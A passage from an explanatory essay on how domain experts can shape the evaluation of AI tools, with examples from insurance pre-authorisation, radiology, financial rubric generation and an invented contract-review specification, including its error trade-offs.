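Developers also tend to write test cases that are too clear-cut, because they don't know where the difficult ones are. *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (Lovejoy, 2025) gives an example from Anterior, an American company where Lovejoy was head of clinical AI. Its software helps health insurers decide whether a treatment is necessary. Before a knee operation, the software might have to check that the patient has had at least six weeks of unsuccessful treatment without surgery. The notes might record that she began physiotherapy eight weeks ago, but not whether she continued it. Her knee may also have improved without recovering fully, and somebody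 has to decide whether that counts as unsuccessful treatment. A clinician can turn each of these doubts into a test case.

Experts will sometimes disagree about such cases. Developers often choose the label by majority vote or by averaging, but this hides the reason for the dispute. If one reviewer overlooked a page, she can correct her answer. If the insurer's rule is ambiguous, the insurer has to clarify it. And if two good physicians weigh the risks of surgery differently, the system shouldn't be penalized for agreeing with either.

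After launch, experts can review real decisions. Anterior's clinicians mark each decision as right or wrong, and record whether each error came from misreading the notes, poor medical reasoning or misapplying the insurer's rules. Managers can then see which type of mistake causes the most harmful errors. Developers who see only the number of mistakes may spend months fixing a common type that harms nobody. Lovejoy suggests giving an engineer 100 recent cases with the same type of mistake, then checking that the fix hasn't made other cases worse.

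### Five tools in one radiology department

Labels written by experts can still leave out much of what the experts know. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, describe 11 months of fieldwork in the radiology department of a large American hospital in 2019. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were deciding whether to adopt AI tools. The researchers observed 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

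The managers evaluated five tools. One estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, one outlined brain tumours, two assessed possible breast cancers, and one sorted chest X-rays by urgency. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

At first the managers compared AUCs and checked the credentials of the physicians who had labelled the developers' data. They then ran their own pilot studies, with the hospital's radiologists supplying most of the correct answers, and the results surprised them. One manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Another wondered whether the bone-age tool had learned a different standard from the hospital's, since radiologists use several atlases to judge bone age.

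Lebovitz and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". Know-what is the recorded answer, such as "probably benign", and know-how is the way an expert reaches and checks it. The breast ultrasound tool, for example, analysed two regions that a physician had marked on an image. A radiologist who is unsure can also look at the mammogram, order another scan or a biopsy, and follow the patient over time, but the label records only the conclusion.

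*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later article for managers, describes a breast cancer tool whose developers had asked a panel of radiologists to judge each case from a single mammogram. The developers treated the panel's judgements as the correct answers and reported that the tool outperformed every expert in the test. They called the comparison fair because the radiologists and the tool saw the same image. But the hospital's managers considered this a dangerous way to check a diagnosis. Their standard was the biopsy result and the patient's health over the following years. The test therefore showed that the tool was good at a task that no careful radiologist would attempt. The managers decided to work with the hospital's own data scientists on a new tool with better labels.

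The fieldwork has limits as evidence against the tools. In the pilots, the managers mostly compared the tools with the opinions of one or two radiologists, which are also know-what. A poor score could mean that a tool had learned another hospital's habits, though that would hardly explain mistaking scalp for tumour. The study covers one department and tools from 2019. A newer model would probably draw better outlines, but if its labels came from single images, its score would still be weak evidence about patients. *Position* (2026) notes that developers also reuse labelled data in settings unlike the one it came from.

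Experts can improve a label. For the chest X-ray tool, for example, the managers changed an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". An enlarged heart is a real medical finding, but the tool was meant to decide which scans radiologists should read first, and the change altered how many patients moved up the queue. Someone who knew medicine but not the tool's purpose might have called the new label a mistake.

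### Drifting towards what is easy to predict

Software can now train a model on a proposed prediction target within seconds, so people can try many targets in one sitting. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested whether this helps people choose better ones. They asked each of 48 science and engineering students who had studied machine learning to choose a target that would identify students whose grades or mental health had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic.

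For each task, the students could use any one of ten survey answers as the target or join two with "or", which gave 55 possibilities. For example, a survey respondent might count as having mental health problems if she worried about her mental health or felt angry in class. The researchers made four versions of the software. One gave no recommendations, and the other three ranked targets by relevance to the goal, by the model's recall, or by both. All four showed the recall of a model trained on the chosen target. Each student used two versions.

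Students who had no recommendations, or had targets ranked by recall, chose targets that the model predicted better but that were less relevant to the goal. Without recommendations, they tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards ones with higher recall. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. The bias was much weaker when the software also displayed a relevance score. Students rated their final choices as moderately relevant whichever version of the software they used, so those who drifted probably didn't notice.

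Recall is particularly easy to raise by broadening the target. More students then count as cases, and a model with a fixed cut-off usually catches a larger share of cases when they are common.

A language model produced the relevance scores by comparing the wording of each target with the goal. This method is crude, but the pattern was the same when the researchers used the students' own judgements of relevance. The researchers picked survey answers for which relevance and recall conflicted, so the experiment shows that people can drift but doesn't measure how often they do in practice. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may resist drift better than students. A developer can still take the simple precaution of having experts rank the possible labels before anyone sees how well a model predicts them.

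### Can software write the criteria?

Experts' time is expensive, so researchers have tried to generate rubrics automatically. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for questions financial analysts ask, such as how much debt a company has relative to its earnings. The rubrics' criteria include the figures or facts that a correct answer should contain.

Experts first write general guidance on evidence, calculations and how to award points. Language models use this guidance to draft reusable criteria for 200 types of task, and the experts screen those criteria. For each new question, one model researches the expected values from sources published before a set date and drafts the rubric. A model from another company reopens the sources and recalculates every value. Ordinary code enforces rules about points and dates, and a person intervenes if a rubric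 keeps failing.

Lee and colleagues compared these rubrics with experts' own on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Expert criteria matched | Matched with the same expected value | Average difference in an answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 77.7% | 60.8% | 19.0 points |
| FrontierFinance | 44.6% | 40.7% | 22.2 points |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 93.5% | 80.8% | 19.2 points |

The middle column matters most for checking facts. A criterion such as "states the debt ratio" can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one unless it includes the correct ratio. The best simpler method matched 32.5% to 46.4% of criteria with their values. Without its review stages, the new system's figure on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 41.9%, so checking accounted for much of the benefit.

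The generated rubrics ranked answers in broadly the same order as the experts' rubrics did, so a developer could use them to compare two versions of a product. But if experts had set a pass mark of 70, the developer couldn't safely apply it to the generated scores, because the two sets of scores differed by around 20 points out of 100.

Leaving out an expert's criterion doesn't always make a generated rubric worse. On FrontierFinance, which had the lowest match, many of the experts' criteria required facts that the question hadn't asked for. Three in-house analysts also compared both rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgements and the experts' in 21, with seven ties. The experts' rubrics contained errors on three questions. One error was the claim that two divisions of Intel had lost revenue in 2024, when both had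 grown.

The generated rubrics also had faults. One gave half its points for a new chief executive's name and start date, though most of the question was about how the share price had reacted. Automatic review can check a figure against its source, but it can't guarantee that the model understood an ambiguous question as the analyst meant it. Several of the researchers work for LinqAlpha, the company that led the project, so a review by outside analysts would be stronger evidence. The researchers also haven't tested the rubrics as training rewards, where a small gap can do much more damage than in a benchmark.

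The system saves experts from writing a new rubric for every question and every date, but it needs more computing time than simpler methods. Experts still have to decide what good work is, because their guidance controls every later step. If that guidance omits the client's tolerance for risk, the system can produce thousands of well-sourced rubrics that omit it too.

### Disagreement, cost and self-interest

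One objection to involving experts is that they often disagree. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians who rated visits in Kenya scored below 0.3 and the PRBench experts scored about 0.6. In a check before Guo and colleagues' experiment, students judging which of two targets was more relevant scored 0.45 and 0.49.

In the *FinAutoRubric* review, agreement among the three analysts was only 0.03 after correcting for chance. They gave the same verdict on 67% of paired judgements, but chance alone would produce about 66% because all three usually preferred the generated rubric. They hardly agreed on which questions were exceptions, and their written reasons help explain why. One analyst wanted most of the points to go to a usable final answer, while another wanted credit for each step so that a grader could see where a calculation went wrong. Both approaches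 are reasonable, and a firm has to choose between them based on how it will use the scores.

The choice of experts can change which product is rated best. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used 149 physicians from 36 American states. Its results contrasted with those of an earlier study, in which 12 physicians at one institution rated general-purpose AI tools above specialised ones on several measures. The questions and uses may also have differed, so the larger panel isn't necessarily right. Replacing physicians with AI judges wouldn't settle the matter, because the AI judges in the larger study often ranked the tools differently from the physicians and were overconfident.

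Taking part can also burden experts. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. Some worried about what would happen to their knowledge once it was in the training data. When the team couldn't get enough examples from them, it generated more. A teaching chatbot carries less risk than a medical one, but overworked physicians are unlikely to tolerate repetitive labelling any better.

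Developers can reduce this burden by asking experts only for what needs their judgement and leaving tasks such as checking dates to a program. Anterior's clinicians can judge a decision, name the type of mistake and suggest missing knowledge while they have the case open, which is quicker than three separate reviews. Developers and experts should also agree in advance on payment and on how developers may use the experts' work.

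Experts may defend their habits or their employers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), three physicians rated medical answers by doctors and by an AI system. They rated the two about equally when they didn't know the source, but gave the AI answers significantly lower marks for accuracy, completeness and strength when they did. Three physicians are too few to represent the profession, but hiding the source takes little effort and removes this bias.

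Experts can also appeal to their know-how out of self-interest. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research on how professions fend off competition by using skills that outsiders can't easily judge. A radiologist who says that a tool lacks her know-how may be right, or she may be protecting her job. She should be able to name cases where her extra steps changed the diagnosis, and the hospital can then check which diagnosis was correct.

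### Who would put wrong denials first?

Skilled, honest experts may still not represent the people their decisions affect. Lovejoy says that Anterior's insurer customers most want to reduce false approvals, which are approvals of care the patient didn't need. This would save insurers money, but he also points out that an unnecessary operation exposes the patient to risk for no benefit. Clinical experts and customers define the measures together.

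A patient waiting for a knee operation and the surgeon who requested it would probably both consider wrong denials the most important error to avoid, but neither of them buys the software. Suppose an insurer can choose between two cut-offs, with these invented results for 1,000 requests.

| Cut-off | Wrong approvals | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 90 |
| Lenient | 40 | 20 |

The strict cut-off gives the insurer what it asked for, but the lenient one does less harm overall if a wrong denial is more than 43% as bad as a wrong approval. If a clinician reviews every request that the software doesn't approve, a wrong denial may mean only a short delay. Without that review, the patient may go without treatment. Physicians can estimate the medical harm in each case, but they aren't trained to weigh it against the insurer's money.

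Readers can't tell from Anterior's published score whether wrong approvals or wrong denials are more common. Lovejoy reports that the F1 score rose from 95.73% to 99.24% in eight weeks with one customer, but doesn't give the number of cases or explain how the company tested them. If the system approved 9,000 requests correctly, an F1 of 99.24% would leave about 138 errors, and the score would be the same whether all of them were wrong approvals or all were wrong denials.

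Patients or their advocates should therefore help to set the ratio between the two errors, and the insurer should report both. Independent physicians should also review a random sample of denials, because few patients appeal and wrong denials would otherwise go unnoticed. Lenders have a similar gap in expertise, since a credit officer can judge who is likely to default, but a debt adviser knows more about borrowers who skipped meals to keep up their payments.

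### A specification for a contract-review tool

Lovejoy suggests prioritising the reduction of missed critical terms in contract analysis, but someone still has to decide which terms are critical. In the invented specification below, a law firm reviews 4,000 supplier contracts a year for a chain of pharmacies. The tool screens each contract first, and a lawyer then reads only the clauses it flags.

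| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target outcome | The chain signs no contract containing a term that its managers would have refused had they understood it, and signs acceptable contracts without needless delay. |
| Intolerable errors | Missing a clause that makes the chain's liability unlimited, lets a supplier reuse patients' data, or lets a supplier delay telling pharmacies about a faulty medicine. |
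| Test | 300 such clauses in contracts that the developer has never seen, including at least 100 from real contracts. Lawyers write the rest. |
| Threshold | No misses among the 300. In use, the tool flags a possible critical clause at a probability of 0.2% and any other departure from the chain's policy at 10%. |
| Disputes | A senior lawyer at the firm decides what a clause means. The chain's managers decide whether its risk is acceptable, but its privacy officer can veto data clauses and its chief pharmacist can veto recall clauses. |
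| Withdrawal | Two missed critical clauses within a year, in random checks of 100 contracts each quarter. |

More than one kind of expert should help list the intolerable errors. A contract lawyer would think of unlimited liability, but only a pharmacist might realise how dangerous a late recall notice could be. Lawyers also know that a contract can impose unlimited liability without using that phrase. They might write a test contract that limits liability in section 12 and removes the limit in an appendix. A developer who searched only for the phrase would never think to test this.

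If the tool misses none of the 300 clauses, its true miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, provided the test clauses resemble those in future contracts. A tool that misses only 0.5% of critical clauses would still fail this test 78% of the time. Two lawyers should therefore read the same contracts without the tool. If they miss several critical clauses, the chain might reasonably accept a few misses from the tool, but it should decide how many before anyone sees the tool's score.

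The probability thresholds come from the chain's cost estimates. Suppose a false flag takes $10 of a lawyer's time and a missed critical clause costs $5,000 on average, since most such clauses never lead to a dispute. The tool should then flag a clause if the probability that it is critical is above about 0.2%. Missing a departure from ordinary policy, such as payment within 30 days instead of 60, might cost $90, which gives a threshold of 10%. No tool can reliably estimate a probability of 0.2%, so in practice the tool should flag every clause about liability, patient data or recalls.

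The chain should choose these figures itself because, as the client, it has the right to set the objectives, and because the firm has a financial interest in the choice. A firm that charges by the hour earns more when there are more flags to read, while one that charges a fixed fee for each contract profits more when there are fewer.

For the quarterly checks, a lawyer who hasn't seen the tool's output reads 100 randomly chosen contracts in full. The first time the tool misses a critical clause, the lawyers go back to reading whole contracts until they find the cause. If it misses a second within a year, the firm withdraws it, even if it has saved thousands of hours. If the tool missed a critical clause in 1% of contracts, the firm would have about a 91% chance of withdrawing it within a year. If it missed one in only 0.1% of contracts, the chance would be about 6%.
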